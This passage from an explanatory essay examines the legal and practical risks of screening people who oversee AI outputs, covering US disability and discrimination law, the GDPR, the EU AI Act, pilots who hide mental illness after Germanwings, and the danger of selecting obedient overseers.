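An employer may require a medical examination after making a job offer if everyone entering the same type of job has to take it. The employer must keep the results confidential. If it rejects someone because of a disability, it must show that the reason is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the reason is safety, it must show that the person poses a significant risk of substantial harm that reasonable adjustments can't sufficiently reduce. A general belief that depressed people make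 careless overseers would not meet that standard.

Planted-error tests are much simpler under disability law, because employers may ask applicants to demonstrate job tasks before an offer. Employers must still make reasonable adjustments, such as larger text for an applicant with poor sight, and they may not give medical examinations at this stage. In the EEOC's example, an employer may ask an applicant to lift a 30-pound box, but taking her blood pressure afterwards makes the test a medical examination. Using a heart-rate monitor to see how candidates handle a missed error could also make the test a medical examination.

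### Tests that exclude some groups more than others

Even if a test complies with disability law, applicants can challenge it under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act if it disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex, whether or not the employer intended to discriminate. The employer must then show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Tests of ability and knowledge tend to show larger differences between racial groups than personality questionnaires do, so a planted-error test may be more vulnerable to such a challenge.

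Federal guidelines from 1978 include a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Agencies generally regard a group's pass rate as evidence of unequal impact if it is less than 80% of the most successful group's. If two groups' average scores differ by half a standard deviation, a pass mark that half of the higher-scoring group meets will pass about 31% of the other group, a ratio of 62%. A lenient mark that passes 90% of the higher-scoring group will pass about 78% of the other, a ratio of 87%, which satisfies the rule. Strict pass marks make sense when missed errors would be very harmful, but they are also the most likely to lead to a lawsuit.

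The federal government is retreating from these guidelines. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced an opinion that they are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. In the department's view, an employer only has to show that a test is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. The EEOC later sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its version for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda had projected a final decision in November 2026 and a start date in January 2027.

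But the opinion did not change the statute. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, notes that rejected applicants can still sue and states can enforce their own laws. Former EEOC leaders also warned that the opinion would encourage employers to use screening tools, including AI tools, that nobody has properly checked against the job. A study showing that the test predicts missed errors at work is therefore also an employer's best legal defence.

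### European limits on personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection. Employers may use such data only under narrow exceptions, such as occupational medicine or obligations under employment law. Explicit consent is another exception, but European regulators doubt that job applicants can consent freely, since they may not be hired if they refuse.

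Personality scores are personal data under the GDPR, although they are not on its list of specially protected data. An employer needs a lawful reason to collect them, may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose and must delete them when it no longer needs them. An employer would struggle to argue that it needs a test with a validity close to zero. A questionnaire that reveals depression may also produce health data, which is specially protected, even if the employer calls it a personality test.

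The GDPR also gives people the right, with limited exceptions, not to face a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. An employer who lets software reject everyone below a pass mark, with no meaningful human review, would probably be making such a decision.

Additional rules will apply if the screening tool is itself an AI system. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page on which systems are high-risk, gives the example of a tool that scores applicants' answers and ranks the applicants for interview. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* notes that such a tool can be high-risk even if a recruiter formally makes the final decision. *Recital 57* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an explanatory passage of the Act, also covers systems that allocate tasks according to personal traits. An employer who used AI to send the riskiest outputs to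 the overseers with the best trait scores would therefore come under the same rules. Adding up the points on a paper questionnaire would not normally count as AI.

From December 2027, employers that use a high-risk screening tool will have to tell applicants about it, and inform current staff and their representatives before using it on staff. They will also have to appoint a competent person to oversee the tool. That person may accept the tool's wrong scores as readily as other overseers accept an AI's wrong diagnoses.

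### Pilots who hide illness

Screening can lead people to hide illness, as a case from aviation suggests. On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. He had had severe depression during his training. French investigators reported in 2016 that he had seen several doctors in the months before the crash, and that one had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before it. Neither he nor the doctors told the airline or the aviation authority. The investigators thought he probably feared losing his right to fly, and noted that he had no insurance against the loss of income.

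In response, the EU has since February 2021 required airlines to have pilots psychologically assessed before they start regular commercial flying, and to offer a support programme that does not punish those who use it. A single assessment might not have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot, because the investigators dated his relapse to December 2014, when he was already flying for the airline. The support programme deals more directly with his reason for staying silent.

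In a 2016 survey by Wu and colleagues, 12.6% of about 1,850 airline pilots met the threshold for depression, and 4.1% reported suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks. In a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, about 56% of 3,765 American pilots said they had avoided medical care because they feared losing their medical certificate, and about 27% said they had withheld or misrepresented information on the health questionnaire. The pilots chose whether to take part, so those with bad experiences may be over-represented, but even if the true share were half as large, more than a quarter of pilots would have avoided care. The study covered medical certification in the United States, so it doesn't measure the effects of Europe's psychological assessments.

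A rule that removes anyone with a diagnosis can leave an employer with more untreated people than before, because it can deter people from seeking treatment. Suppose 100 of a firm's 1,000 overseers are depressed, and 60 of them would normally seek treatment. If the rule halves that number, the firm loses the 30 who get treatment and keeps 70 who are untreated, up from 40.

American regulators have been moving towards treating pilots rather than excluding them. In 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration began letting some pilots fly while taking one of four antidepressants. In 2024 a committee it had appointed made 24 recommendations for removing barriers to mental health care, and in September 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill to make the agency act on them.

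Most AI overseers don't need a medical certificate, so they have less to lose by seeing a doctor, but they may have more reason to hide their mistakes. If reported mistakes count towards removal, an overseer who realises she approved a wrong output may say nothing, and the error will go uncorrected. The employer can avoid this problem by judging overseers on errors it has planted, which it already knows about, and leaving voluntary reports out of the score.

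### Screening out people who object

Agreeableness and conscientiousness are linked to better teamwork, but selecting overseers for these traits may also select for obedience. This matters because an overseer has to contradict a machine, and sometimes a manager who wants the work finished. In *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, Bègue and colleagues (2015) interviewed 66 people who had taken part in a French television version of Milgram's obedience experiment. A host had told them to give another contestant electric shocks, which were fake. The more agreeable and conscientious participants had been willing to give stronger shocks. The study was small and measured obedience to a person rather than an AI, but it is a good reason not to assume that selecting for either trait is safe.

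Screening can also give a manager a way to dismiss criticism. Suppose a radiologist rejects many of an AI tool's flags on children's scans because the tool is unreliable with children. Her manager, who has a target for AI use, sees her low score on a trust questionnaire and moves her to other work as an "AI sceptic". Her replacement accepts the flags, and nobody investigates the tool. A rule like the one in the Personnel Reliability Program, under which an official's loss of confidence in someone is enough to remove them, would make it easier to move her.

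That would also make it harder to comply with the AI Act. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an AI's output. Under Article 26, an organisation that has reason to think a system presents a serious risk must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities. The organisation will often learn of the risk from an overseer who objects. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, but if a manager quietly moves a worker because of a test score, the worker may find it hard to prove retaliation.

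### Appeal, review and training

A right of appeal is most useful when people can check the result. A candidate who failed a planted-error test can argue that one of the supposed errors was an acceptable answer, and an expert can decide whether she is right. She has no comparable way to show that a questionnaire mismeasured her agreeableness. In the EU, she can also ask to see the evidence, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that exam answers and examiners' comments are personal data. If she has criticised a manager, someone else should decide her appeal.

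Screening results should also expire. The employer could delete overseers' previous scores when it retests them after a major update to the AI, so that a label such as "AI sceptic" doesn't stay in someone's file for years.

An employer can avoid much of the harm by using screening results to decide who needs training. A false positive then means a few hours of unnecessary training instead of a lost job, so people have less reason to fake their answers or hide their difficulties. European law may also impose fewer requirements, since the Commission's examples of systems that are not high-risk include one that only gives employees feedback on voluntary training. That example would no longer apply if managers used the same results to decide promotions, and staff would soon stop trusting the employer's promise to use them only for training. The employer should therefore put in writing who can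 see the results and what they may use them for.

Training won't work for everyone. An employer may still have to take oversight duties away from someone who keeps approving dangerous errors after several attempts to help. But the employer would then be basing the decision on repeated mistakes in realistic work, which the person has had a chance to see, dispute and correct.
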